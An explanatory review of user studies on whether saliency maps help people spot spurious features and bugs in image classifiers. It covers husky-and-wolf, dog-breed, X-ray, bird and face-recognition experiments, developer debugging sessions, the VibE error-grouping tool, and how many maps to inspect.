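Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs in which wolves appeared against snow and huskies did not, so the model learned to use snow as evidence of a wolf. They asked participants whether they trusted the model, showed them LIME maps, and asked again. After seeing the maps, participants were more likely to say that the model relied on the background. Some of that change may have come from the repeated question rather than the maps, because asking people again whether they trust a model can suggest that something is wrong with it.

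Colin and colleagues repeated the husky and wolf test with separate groups. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and ran three experiments. Each experiment had about 240 usable participants, split into eight conditions of about 30 people. In each of three sessions, participants first studied five photographs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, a map for each photograph. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new photographs, shown without maps.

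The score therefore measures how well a person has understood the model. A participant who has noticed that the model relies on snow will predict "wolf" for a husky standing in it, which counts as correct because the model also answers "wolf". The researchers balanced the photographs to make the model right on half of them, so a participant who just named the animal would score about 50 per cent.

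The table shows the average score over the three sessions. The second and third experiments, on leaves and foxes, used the same procedure with other models.

| What participants saw while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map of what stands out in the photograph, computed without the model | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
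| Gradient multiplied by the input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

For the huskies and wolves, people predicted the model's answers significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad maps than with no map, but not with the other three attribution methods. The gain from Grad-CAM was large. People with its maps predicted about four in five answers correctly, while people without maps did only a little better than someone who just named the animal in each image, even after studying 15 of the model's answers.

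The maps in the second row of the table highlighted whatever was eye-catching in the photograph and had no connection to the model. Participants who got these maps did slightly worse than participants with no map. This rules out the explanation that any coloured overlay helps by making people pay closer attention.

This is the best evidence that maps can help people recognise a biased model, though the task favoured the maps. The bias filled the background, so even a coarse map could show it. Half of the predictions were also wrong, which gave participants a reason to look for an odd rule. A developer facing an implicit failure sees only correct predictions. Müller found that in tasks about the model, maps usually helped more when the prediction was wrong, so they may help less with implicit failures.

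The leaves came from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. This experiment tested whether people could learn a sound strategy from a model, not whether they could spot a biased one. Maps helped here too, and the plain gradient, which had helped little in the husky experiment, was among the best methods. The highlighted veins and leaf edges apparently showed people where to look.

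The fox task tested whether the maps help explain a model's errors. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confuses kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to learn when it would do so. No attribution method beat the no-map condition. Grad-CAM, the best method for the huskies, had the lowest average, though the differences between the conditions were not significant. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If the ears are bright for both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responds to pointed ears or to broad ones.

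To test this idea, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked in each experiment. The maps helped less when the regions looked more alike. The experiments covered only three pairs of classes and used three different models, so other differences could explain the pattern. Still, it fits the snow example well. Snow and grass look very different, so a viewer who sees where the model found its evidence can tell what that evidence was.

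They also compared their results with a standard faithfulness test, which deletes the most highlighted pixels first and records how far the model's score drops. Attribution methods that did well on this test were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less so. A developer who picks a method by its benchmark score could therefore end up with one that is hard to learn from.

According to Müller, *CRAFT* reported the same pattern across all three tasks: maps helped with the biased classifier and the leaves but not with the foxes. *CRAFT* also tested maps combined with example images that show what the model recognised in the highlighted area. This combination helped more than maps alone for the biased classifier and the leaves but made no difference for the foxes, which counts against the idea that viewers were only missing information about what the model recognised.

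### Rating a model for sale

Predicting a model's answers is very different from deciding whether to release it. In the 2020 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They came from a university mailing list, and more than 80 per cent reported some experience with machine learning. They looked at photographs of four dog breeds at a time, each with the model's label and a saliency map, and rated whether the model was ready for customers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The maps were made with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients.

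The model was a ResNet-50 that sorted dogs into ten breeds. Participants judged it in five conditions:

- a sound model;
- a model trained on photographs in which every breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and blue sky for chihuahuas;
- a model trained on random labels;
- a model whose last layer had lost its trained weights;
- a sound model given breeds it had never been trained on.

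The model without bugs got median ratings of 4 with the plain gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. The model that relied on backgrounds got medians of 2, 2 and 3. Participants were much firmer about the other three bugs. The model with random labels, for example, got medians of 1, 2 and 1.

The researchers concluded from participants' reasons for their ratings that people judge mainly by the predictions and not by the maps. That is true of the three bugs that participants firmly rejected. Those bugs produce wrong labels, and a person who knows dogs can see without a map that a pug has been labelled a beagle. But the researchers tested the biased model on photographs with the same backgrounds it had learned from, so its labels probably revealed little of the bias. Most participants noticed the problem on the maps, choosing the reason that the map did not highlight the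 part of the image they expected. Even so, their ratings varied widely, and some of them still recommended the model.

The ratings also depended on the attribution method. With SmoothGrad, the average rating was 3.77 for the sound model and 1.98 for the biased one. Participants who saw only Integrated Gradients maps could not tell the two models apart, and rated the biased one slightly higher on average, at 3.05 against 2.81.

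It's hard to say how much of the drop with SmoothGrad is due to the maps, because the paper describes no group that rated the models without them. The photographs alone may have made testers suspicious, since someone who sees every chihuahua in front of a blue sky might wonder whether the model relies on the sky.

A separate part of the paper shows why maps could help with backgrounds and not with other bugs. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest. Given only the empty backgrounds, the network still predicted the expected label, "bird" or "dog", 97 per cent of the time, so it relied on the backgrounds, and the maps highlighted them. The researchers then trained a network with 10 per cent of the labels flipped. The map for a wrongly labelled training photograph looked much the same as the map from a network trained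 with the right label, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. A developer could not find the wrong labels by looking at such maps. When the researchers reset a network's weights, the result depended on the attribution method. Some methods, including guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back), produced nearly the same map after the upper layers had been reset.

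### A bias that nobody has mentioned

In the 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when the developer doesn't know what the spurious feature might be. They trained two convolutional networks, a small one and a ResNet-50, on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the model had to estimate the child's stage of development, and every training image of a child before puberty carried the tag.

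They confirmed each bias before computing any maps. The test takes images that lack the mark and that the model assigns to some other class, adds the mark, and counts how many switch to the marked class:

$$\text{spurious score}=\frac{\text{images that switch to the marked class}}{\text{images tested}}$$

If adding the tag changes the model's prediction to "before puberty" for 90 out of 100 X-rays of older children, the score is 0.90. The researchers called a model biased if it scored above 0.85 for one of the marks, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for all of them.

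A developer who doesn't know about the tag may well look at maps of X-rays without one. These maps can't highlight a missing tag, so the bias could only show up indirectly. To check for this, the researchers compared the biased model's maps of untagged images with a sound model's maps of the same images. For the tag, the similarity between the two models' SmoothGrad maps was 0.39 on the hands, 0.33 on the knees and 0.41 on the dogs. The researchers conclude that the maps do not reveal unsuspected biases.

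The argument is more convincing than the numbers. On the researchers' scale, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the two models' maps did differ noticeably. But a developer normally has no unbiased version of the model for comparison, and the difference would not reveal that a hospital tag was the cause.

The result applies best when the available images happen to lack the spurious feature. How often developers would be in this position is a separate question. The photographer's tag, for example, was common in the test photographs of horses, so anyone who looked through enough maps would come across it. To confirm a suspicion, the researchers advise computing maps for images that contain the suspected feature and for the class associated with it, but this requires developers to already suspect a particular feature.

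*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective for detecting unknown spurious features. It proposes a way to score different types of explanation on one scale. But the scores rate the methods themselves, and Colin's results show that a method's score can be a poor guide to how much it helps people.

For the experiment with people, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The task was again to say whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on the same scale from 1 to 5. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on spurious features and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. One kind was SmoothGrad maps. Another was TCAV,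 which scores how much a class depends on a concept that the developer has chosen in advance, such as "hospital tag". The third was a list of the training images that had most influenced the prediction. These are the median ratings:

| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Biased model, no warning | Biased model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
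| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A useful explanation should lower the ratings for the biased model without changing those for the sound one. Among participants who were given no warning, SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating for the biased model from 4 to 3, a significant difference. The list of training images had the same effect on that rating, but participants who saw it also gave the sound model a 3, so it seems to have made them warier in general.

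The warning made little difference to people who had maps. Their median for the biased model was 3 with or without it, and with the warning the difference from the predictions-only group was no longer significant. Only TCAV combined with a warning brought the median down to 2. This may be because TCAV gave people a score for the concept they had just been warned about, while people with maps had to work out what a bright patch meant.

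### Why Müller and Adebayo disagree

Müller counts both Adebayo papers as evidence that maps help people detect bias, because people with maps were less likely to recommend a biased model and more likely to recommend a sound one. Adebayo and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, writing in 2020 that participants failed to identify faulty models using the maps, and in 2022 that none of the explanations was effective for people who had not been warned.

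Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Müller asks whether the maps moved people's ratings in the right direction, while Adebayo and colleagues ask whether people rejected the biased model. In the 2022 experiment, the median rating in the group that had no warning was one point lower with the maps than with predictions alone. That is the right direction, but the median was still 3 on a five-point scale, which is neutral rather than a rejection.

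I would not expect a map to settle whether a model is fit for release, so the drop in ratings from 4 to 3 seems useful to a developer if it leads to a proper test. It would be of little use to a company that shows testers some maps, collects their ratings and releases any model rated 3.

The 2020 paper is weaker support for Müller's reading. Participants with maps preferred the sound model to the biased one, but without a no-map condition, the study can't show that the maps caused this preference. The reasons participants gave suggest that the maps played a part.

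Müller's review also misattributes a finding from the 2020 study to the 2022 study. The finding was that maps helped people judge models with spurious features but didn't help with wrong labels, reset weights or unfamiliar inputs. The 2022 study tested only spurious features, so it doesn't show how well maps work for other kinds of bug.

### Bright patches that the model ignores

A tester also needs to know when a model is *not* biased. Here the maps do worse, and the 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues offers a reason. The researchers gave tagged images to biased models and to sound ones, and measured how closely each SmoothGrad map resembled an ideal map that highlights the tag and nothing else:

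| Model | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, relies on the tag | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Sound, ignores the tag | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

The similarity measure can barely tell the two kinds of model apart on the knee and dog images. A developer who sees the tag highlighted in the map of a knee X-ray might conclude that the model relies on it, even though adding or removing the tag would hardly ever change the model's answer. The measure compares whole images, and large dark areas common to both maps may raise the scores, so the true gap could be wider. Still, the maps of sound models did respond to the tag.

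That may explain the result of the ninth publication in Müller's table. In *Interpretability beyond feature attribution* (2018), which introduced TCAV, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues showed people saliency maps from models that classified images containing captions. The participants had to work out whether a model used the picture or the caption. A caption is about as visible as a spurious feature can be, and the participants knew it was one of the two possibilities. According to Müller, they still could not reliably tell from the maps. Knowing to check the caption doesn't help if the maps highlight it whether or not the model uses it.

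Achtibat and colleagues found a similar imbalance. Their participants judged whether a model relied on an artefact, and maps were more useful for recognising that it did than that it did not. Participants did better than chance with one attribution method, Grad-CAM, but not with another, Integrated Gradients. As in *CRAFT*, they did best when they also saw examples of what the model had recognised in the highlighted area.

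### Biases with no place in the picture

Snow, tags and captions all occupy a region that a map can highlight. The blurred background in the 2022 experiments does too, but a viewer who sees it highlighted may not think of blur, because the model might be responding to a colour or an object there. All four attribution methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested struggled to show that the biased models relied on the blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for. TCAV also struggled to show this.

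Many of the biases that people worry about most, such as a face-recognition system that works less well for one group, may not correspond to any region of an image. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) tested a case like this with convolutional face-recognition models. They trained one model on a balanced set of synthetic faces. A second model's training data showed dark-skinned faces only from the front, and a third's showed light-skinned faces only from the front. Forty people each made 32 comparisons of maps from pairs of these models. The maps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that had exposed the photographer's tag.

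When participants compared the fair model with the one that had too few views of dark-skinned faces, they chose the fair model 52.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. When they compared it with the model that had too few views of light-skinned faces, they chose the *biased* model 58.1 per cent of the time, which was significantly different from chance (p = 0.005). Participants' confidence did not indicate which model was fair.

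The researchers tested the 58.1 per cent figure with a binomial test, which treats every choice as independent, but each participant made many choices and may have repeated the same mistake. The evidence that maps mislead people is therefore probably weaker than the p-value suggests. There is firmer evidence that the maps did not help, since participants showed no clear preference for the fair model in either pairing.

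This task was unsurprisingly hard. If a model's training images show one group only from the front, the bias comes from missing images, so there is no telltale object, such as a cactus, for the map to highlight. The model's maps would presumably be bright on eyes, noses and mouths, like those of any face-recognition model. To spot the bias, a viewer would have to know how a sound model's map of a turned head should look, and few people do.

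### What the maps compete with

Whether maps help also depends on what researchers compare them with. Random guessing is the easiest standard to beat, and Müller notes that maps sometimes failed to beat even that. Every study that measured people against guessing had at least one condition in which the maps did not beat it. Colin's comparison with maps unrelated to the model is a stricter test, because it separates what people learn from a map from the effect of having one.

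Plain maps did worse in 76 per cent of the 25 studies that compared them with extended maps or with another kind of explanation, such as similar images from the dataset. Müller warns that many of these studies were meant to promote a new method, so the comparisons were often not neutral.

The choice of participants also limits the results. At least 62 per cent of the 68 studies used laypeople, and only about 6 per cent used AI experts. Crowd workers in Colin's experiments earned $1.40 for a few minutes of looking at images of huskies, whereas a developer knows the training data and can look at hundreds of maps. Expertise might make maps more useful, but there is little evidence for this. In one simple image-classification task, experts gained no more from the maps than laypeople did.

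Developers could also look for a bias in other ways, such as testing the model on photographs of wolves without snow or counting its errors separately for light-skinned and dark-skinned faces. The participants in Colin's and Adebayo's studies could not run such tests.

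## Searching for a bug with saliency maps

At work, developers can look up which classes a model confuses, open any image in the collection and check a guess against hundreds of other images. Balayn and colleagues built a tool that combined these functions with saliency maps, then watched 18 developers use it on the bird classifier for an hour each.

The researchers based the design on 18 earlier interviews and design sessions. In the interviews, they described a model that sorts photographs of rooms and asked developers how they would decide whether it was ready for release. In the design sessions, they also showed mock-ups of the tool, which they revised as they went. Most of the developers they interviewed guessed at what was wrong with the model and went on to a fix without checking the guess.

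In the bird sessions, the researchers told each developer that an intern had collected photographs from the web, trained the classifier for a company that serves bird lovers, and left. The developer had to decide whether the company could release the model and, if not, what to improve. None of the 18 were bird experts, so one page of the tool listed the features that an expert would use for each species. Other pages showed the model's errors, the saliency maps and a ranked list of features described in words, and a search page let developers find images by their contents. Participants thought aloud, and when they found a fault, the researchers asked how they would fix it.

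### From a confusion matrix to a bug

Participants could work in any order, and their approaches differed but shared several steps. A planted fault involving pine grosbeaks illustrates how these steps fit together. Male pine grosbeaks are red and females are yellow, but the training photographs showed males.

The search usually starts from a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Here is the part for two of the ten species. The numbers are invented except for the 1, which is the actual number of goldfinches that the model labelled as grosbeaks.

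| | Labelled pine grosbeak | Labelled American goldfinch |
|---|---|---|
| Pine grosbeaks | 60 | 40 |
| American goldfinches | 1 | 99 |

1. **Choose a starting point.** Most developers pick a cell with many errors, which here means the 40 grosbeaks labelled as goldfinches.
2. **Compare the maps for the two classes.** Clicking on a cell opened four columns of photographs and saliency maps, one column for each cell of the small table above. The correctly labelled grosbeaks are red and the maps are bright on the red parts, while the mislabelled grosbeaks are yellow.
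3. **State a hypothesis about a feature.** In this case, it is that the model recognises a pine grosbeak by the colour red. That is specific enough to be wrong. It implies that yellow grosbeaks will fail, and that other birds will pass for grosbeaks if they look red.
4. **Test it on more images.** The single goldfinch labelled as a grosbeak turned out to look reddish because of the brightness of the photograph, which fits. Yellow grosbeaks that the model labelled correctly would count against the hypothesis, so the developer should look for those too.
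5. **Name the bug.** Reliance on red is how the model fails. The bug is a training set without enough females. Once the developer has named it, the fix is fairly obvious: add photographs of females. Five participants also suggested adding classes to the task, for example by making male and female grosbeaks separate classes.

Developers disagree about the first step. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 developers about how they look for failures, again using a room classifier as the example. Most started with the commonest errors, but two experienced developers started with the rarest, because they thought that solving the hard cases might solve the common ones as well. The red-tinted goldfinch suggests they have a point. It was only one error, but it says more about the colour red than another yellow grosbeak would. (The two papers describe such similar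 interviews that they may share some of them, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.)

Experienced developers in those interviews often looked at images last. They first tried other network designs and training settings, which they could do from habit, without a theory of what was wrong. When they did turn to the maps, some looked at the overall shape before the content. One took very small bright areas as a sign that the model had overfitted, meaning it had memorised its training images.

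Developers stated a few types of hypothesis. The model might use an irrelevant feature, or it might use relevant ones but too few of them. It might give a feature too much or too little weight, for example by relying on tables to recognise a kitchen when dining rooms also have them. Or the photograph might lack a feature the model relies on, such as a bed in a bedroom. Developers also had to choose how specifically to describe a feature. If "wing" didn't separate the correct predictions from the wrong ones, the colour of one part of the wing might.

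Developers most often leave out the fourth step. Only three of the 18 interviewed for *Faulty or Ready?* tested a hypothesis other than by making the fix and seeing whether the model improved. One of the three suspected that the model associated kitchens with the colour white, and would have covered everything that was not white to see whether the probability of "kitchen" rose. Testing by fixing requires a round of training for every guess. It can also make a wrong guess look right, because adding photographs of female grosbeaks gives the model more photographs of grosbeaks, which alone may improve its accuracy.

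### Scores for each feature

The ranked list of features gave participants a faster way to check a guess than opening maps one by one. Each feature on the list came with scores. Suppose the collection has 100 images, the model used a cactus in 20 of them, and it labelled 5 of those 20 correctly:

$$\text{share of images}=\frac{20}{100}=20\%,\qquad \text{share correct}=\frac{5}{20}=25\%$$

A third score, called typicality, measures how strongly the feature is associated with particular predicted classes. It is high for a cactus that appears with every Gila woodpecker and no other bird, and low for a wing, which the model might use for all ten species.

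The tool also gave scores for one predicted class at a time, which are easy to confuse with the first set. If the model labelled 100 images "Gila woodpecker" and 20 of them contain a cactus, the share for the cactus is again 20 per cent. If 5 of those 20 images actually show Gila woodpeckers, the share correct is again 25 per cent. But here all 100 images have the same predicted label, so the scores describe what appears with that label, not how often the model uses cacti overall.

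A score of 25 per cent on the images with the cactus means little without the score on the other 80 images. If the model got 72 of those right (90 per cent), the cactus is clearly associated with errors. If it got only 20 right (25 per cent), the model does equally badly with and without the cactus, and the developer should look for another cause.

A high score can mislead as well. To explain why developers might want such rankings, Balayn and colleagues imagine a model that is right 90 per cent of the time when it uses the cactus and 20 per cent of the time when it uses the breast and belly. A developer who sorted these features by errors would start with the breast and belly, which are good features for telling birds apart, and might never get to the cactus. Typicality is more useful for this kind of fault because it doesn't depend on whether the predictions were correct.

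Features that the model used in only a few images can also mislead developers. If the model used a red bottle twice and was wrong both times, the bottle scores 0 per cent correct and goes to the top of the list of possible problems. Some participants investigated rare features that looked interesting but were not representative of most images. Others used the tool to filter out rare features first.

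### How many bugs the developers found

The researchers gave 1 point for a bug with a relevant fix and 0.5 for a well-described bug without one. Participants scored 3.5 on average, and the best score was 7. The researchers counted two-thirds of the participants as successful. They don't say how many bugs a participant could have found, so the average score can't be converted into a success rate.

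It also overstates what the developers would have found alone. They first explored the model freely, but the researchers then raised the same four failures with everyone to make the sessions comparable. The developers could usually work out a cause for these failures, though some took much longer than others.

Participants with more experience building image models generally did better. Six of the 18 participants had built at most one, five had up to four years of experience, and seven had more. The beginners who found no bugs or only one did not know where to start, how to continue, or what a fix might look like. They succeeded once the researchers described how other participants had used the tool.

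Three of the seven experts also found fewer than two bugs, and the researchers left these three out of the plots. They did not want to look for bugs by examining the model's features. One was interested only in "unknown unknowns", high-confidence errors that nobody has thought to look for. It isn't clear whether the average of 3.5 bugs includes these three experts. If it doesn't, the average for all 18 participants was between 2.9 and 3.2.

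The exclusion matters more for the comparison by experience, because it leaves only four experts in the plotted results. The researchers excluded the other three because their idea of debugging differed from the one the tool supports. That is reasonable if the question is how well people use such a tool once they accept its approach. But for a company deciding whether to give its developers saliency maps, it is important that three of the seven experts had little use for this way of working.

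Rare errors were hard for almost everyone. The model had labelled a single lesser goldfinch as a hairy woodpecker, and only two participants, both experts, came up with a plausible reason. The others said they had no similar errors to compare it with. Some beginners thought rare errors weren't worth their time. Experts pointed out that an error may be rare just because the test collection contains few such images, and that it may still do harm.

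Participants proposed more specific fixes than the developers in the earlier interviews. Three traced failures to how the intern had processed the photographs. For example, the birds might be too small in the frame, or the resolution too low, to show the differences between similar species. However, the earlier interviews concerned a hypothetical model, so participants may have been more specific partly because they had a real one to examine.

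### Coming across implicit failures

The procedure above starts from errors, so it tends to find explicit failures. The model labelled the hooded mergansers correctly by relying on the water, and a developer who only opens the cells with many errors has no reason to look at those images. Participants generally did not think of implicit failures like this one until the researchers prompted them. Those who did find implicit failures did so in one of three ways.

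Some participants found these problems by accident while investigating an error. The four columns include the correct predictions for both classes, so they sometimes noticed that the maps for correct predictions highlighted the background. Others read through the list of features without a particular failure in mind and stopped at a surprising one, such as water or a branch. They also noticed features that belonged to the bird but weren't enough to identify it, such as purple for the mandarin duck. The third way was to deliberately open the cells of correct predictions, usually starting with the least accurate classes, and check whether each highlighted feature was relevant.

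A developer can plan only the third way, and it tends to reach the hooded merganser late because classes the model gets right come near the end of the queue. To find implicit failures, a developer should therefore look at some maps from every class, including classes the model scores perfectly on.

Some developers see no need to check saliency maps when a model performs well. One developer interviewed for Balayn and colleagues' *Faulty or Ready?* stops looking at them once a model reaches 99.9 per cent accuracy. Others would first test the model on new images like those it will process in use, and suspect its features only if the error rate rose. Otherwise they saw no failure, since a feature that looks irrelevant to a person may still produce correct answers. This policy is reasonable for developers who can get such images, but contracts and privacy rules often make that difficult. The maps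 of correct predictions may then be among the few warnings available before release.

### How developers arrived at the wrong bug

Participants also named bugs that the model didn't have. Some looked at very few images, formed a hypothesis, and proposed a fix without checking further. It is easy to form a false hypothesis from a few photographs because they contain so many things. Suppose there are 40 kinds of background object, and each appears in 30 per cent of photographs, independently of the others. The chance that a given object appears in all three of the photographs a developer opens is $0.3^3$, or 2.7 per cent. With 40 kinds of object, on average about one will appear in all three by coincidence.

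One participant decided after a few images that the model relied too much on colour for most species. They then saw colour highlighted in other species too and concluded that they were right. This is confirmation bias, since nearly every bird has some colour for a map to highlight. The guess was partly right, because the model did use red for the grosbeak and green for the parakeet. But the participant did not work out which colours caused problems for which species, and did not look for other bugs.

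A less obvious mistake was to assume that any feature the model used in a correct prediction was relevant, and so to judge the features behind wrong predictions irrelevant. If the model is right about one Gila woodpecker because of the cactus and wrong about another where the map highlights the wings, a developer who makes this mistake concludes that the problem is the wings, when it is actually the cactus. Participants reconsidered when the researchers warned them about this assumption.

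Comparing only two classes at a time carries a similar risk. Red separates grosbeaks from goldfinches, but a feature that separates two classes may not matter for the other eight. Only one participant noticed this, and they got little out of the tool because they then worried that every fix would cause new errors in some other cell.

Participants were also inconsistent about checking their guesses against facts about birds. Two of them worked out that the Gila woodpecker has a brown body and the hairy woodpecker a white one, and that the model had missed this difference. But they did not open the expert page for the pine grosbeak, where they would have learned that males and females have different colours.

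Few participants questioned the maps. Two of the 18 asked how the tool computed them, and nobody suggested that some of the bright pixels might be noise.

### What the maps contributed

The sessions had no control group, so nobody knows how many bugs the developers would have found without saliency maps. The maps were only one part of the tool. Participants could also read feature names, look up what an expert would use, search for images and see the errors side by side. The researchers also supplied hints and warnings.

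Participants could have found some of the faults without looking at a saliency map. The tool puts photographs of mislabelled and correctly labelled grosbeaks in adjacent columns, where anyone can see that the mislabelled birds are yellow and the others are red. A participant who found "water" in the list of features did not need to look at a map either. The maps helped indirectly, since the list depends on them, but the crowd workers who described the bright areas did much of the inspection that a developer would otherwise have to do.

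All but one participant preferred visual explanations to text because they could take in several at a glance, and most of the experts relied mainly on the saliency maps. But several participants had trouble interpreting the maps because they didn't know birds, and used the written feature names to work out what a bright area contained. Preferences are also a poor substitute for a comparison, and the experts said they liked the maps partly because they were used to them.

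A better test would give one group the four columns with maps and another group the same photographs without them. Until someone runs it, the sessions show that developers can find planted bugs with a tool that includes saliency maps, and they show clearly how developers search.

### How many maps to inspect

Participants who generalised from a handful of images needed to look at more, and it is possible to calculate roughly how many more. *A simple formula for the calculation of sample size in pilot studies* (2015) gives the calculation for a similar problem in health research, where the question is how many people a trial run must include for a problem to show up at least once. If a share $p$ of images has a certain pattern in the map, the chance that a randomly chosen image lacks it is $1-p$, and the chance that $n$ random images all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing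 the pattern at least once, this must be no more than 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $p=0.05$ the right-hand side is 58.4, so the developer needs 59 maps.

| Share of images with the pattern | Maps needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the share, which gives 60 maps for 5 per cent and 150 for 2 per cent.

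These are minimum numbers. A single map with a bright patch of water could be a fluke, so a developer may want to see the pattern twice before taking it seriously. For a pattern in 5 per cent of images, that raises the number of maps from 59 to 93. The formula also assumes that the developer recognises the pattern whenever it appears. A developer who recognises it only half the time will notice it in 2.5 per cent of images, and so needs 119 maps to notice it once.

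The images must be a random sample of whatever the developer wants to draw conclusions about. Fifty-nine maps of wrong predictions give no information about implicit failures, which by definition occur among the correct predictions. The number of maps needed also depends on whether the developer samples the whole collection or one class. Suppose the maps highlight water in 30 per cent of the hooded merganser images and in no others, and that all ten species have equally many images. The pattern then affects 3 per cent of the collection, and the developer needs 99 random maps to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Nine maps are enough if they all come from the merganser class. A developer who doesn't know which class is affected would have to look at nine from each of the ten, or 90 maps, which is only slightly fewer than 99. But sampling by class ensures that the developer sees enough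 images of rare species, which a random sample of the whole collection might hardly include.

Once the developer has spotted a pattern, the next question is how common it is. If the brightest area falls on the background in 30 of 200 randomly chosen maps, the estimated share is 15 per cent. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95 per cent confidence interval, and the Wilson formula works well for shares like this one:

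$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share (0.15), $n$ is the number of maps (200) and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The interval runs from about 11 to 21 per cent. With 6 out of 40 maps, the observed share is the same, but the interval runs from about 7 to 29 per cent, which may be too wide to tell whether a later model has improved.

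This interval accounts only for sampling error in how often the maps are bright on the background. If the attribution method is inaccurate, the model may rely on the background more or less often than that. Automatically grouping similar maps, as in the search that uncovered the photographer's tag, reduces the number a person has to open, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the attribution method's accuracy.

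### Starting from groups of errors

Developers can also search for bugs without saliency maps, by finding groups of similar images on which the model does badly. In *VibE*, Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) describe a tool for this. They first interviewed seven engineers at a technology company and found, as in the interviews about room classifiers, that the engineers seldom checked their hypotheses before changing the model or the data. Those who did look for more examples had to do it by hand. One spent an hour or two at a time picking out face images with a particular feature, and kept a file of the ones the model handled badly.

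VibE relies on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or a phrase into a list of 512 numbers, and an image and a phrase that describes it get similar lists. VibE uses these lists to sort the images into groups with similar content, then ranks the groups by how badly the model under test does on them. GPT-4, a language model, then writes a short summary of each group from captions that another model has written for the images.

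To suggest what might be going wrong in a group, the tool gives GPT-4 the captions of the ten images with the worst results and the ten with the best, and asks for ten concepts that fit the worst images better. It then scores each concept by the chance that a random image from the worst ten matches it more closely than a random image from the best ten. There are 100 such pairs, so a concept scores 0.8 if the image with the worse result is the closer match in 80 of them. A concept unrelated to the errors should score about 0.5, though with only 20 images it could score well above that by chance.

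The developer can then type in a concept, collect the matching images from the whole dataset, and compare the model's results on them with its results on the rest. Many developers skip this testing step, which here takes one search instead of an afternoon of picking images.

In one of the case studies, an engineer examined a model that finds and labels objects in photographs. She had the tool sort 4,905 images into 50 groups and opened the group with the worst results, which contained 109 images, mostly of fruit on sale in markets and streets. The cause was inconsistent labelling. The people who labelled the data had sometimes drawn a box around each banana and sometimes around the whole heap. GPT-4 had suggested the concept "fruit in market", and a search for it returned 77 of the 109 images. The model did significantly worse on those 77 than on the remaining 32. It did not do significantly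 worse on the 32 than on the dataset as a whole, but this is weak evidence because 32 images are too few to reveal a modest difference. The first comparison is stronger evidence, and the engineer had also seen the inconsistent boxes.

A saliency map would probably have been little use here, because it would show which pixels the model relied on, and the fault lay in the boxes the model was being compared with. VibE also has the advantage of needing only the model's inputs and results, but it gives no direct evidence of what the model used. In a second case study, the model reconstructed photographs of faces, and it did worst on a group made up mostly of pictures of one woman in headscarves giving speeches. The headscarves might have been the reason, but so might something else the pictures had in common. The engineer searched the whole dataset for headscarves and hats and found that the model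 did worse on those images too, which makes the headscarf explanation more likely.

This approach would probably find the planted fault in the female grosbeaks quickly, because the birds look alike and the model gets them wrong. It would miss the one in the hooded mergansers, because a group of images with no errors never rises to the top of the ranking. Developers still need a way to examine correct predictions for implicit failures, and saliency maps are one way to do that.

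Yuan and colleagues tested VibE on six engineers, who each spent 15 to 20 minutes exploring a model of a type they knew well. All six found places where the model failed and explanations that satisfied them. But the researchers planted no bugs and had no comparison group, so we cannot tell whether the explanations were right, or whether the engineers would have found more or fewer bugs with saliency maps.

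*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested whether people can make sense of the groups that such tools produce. Participants could often describe what most of the images in a group had in common, but the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that fit the description. Different people also formed different hypotheses from the same group. Developers made much the same mistakes with a handful of saliency maps, and in both cases the remedy is to test the hypothesis on images outside the group.

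For the woodpeckers, that test requires images of Gila woodpeckers without a cactus. VibE's search can't reliably find them, because CLIP handles negation badly and may return cacti for "no cactus". The developer would do better to search for a woodpecker on a fence post.

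## What a highlighted region does and does not show

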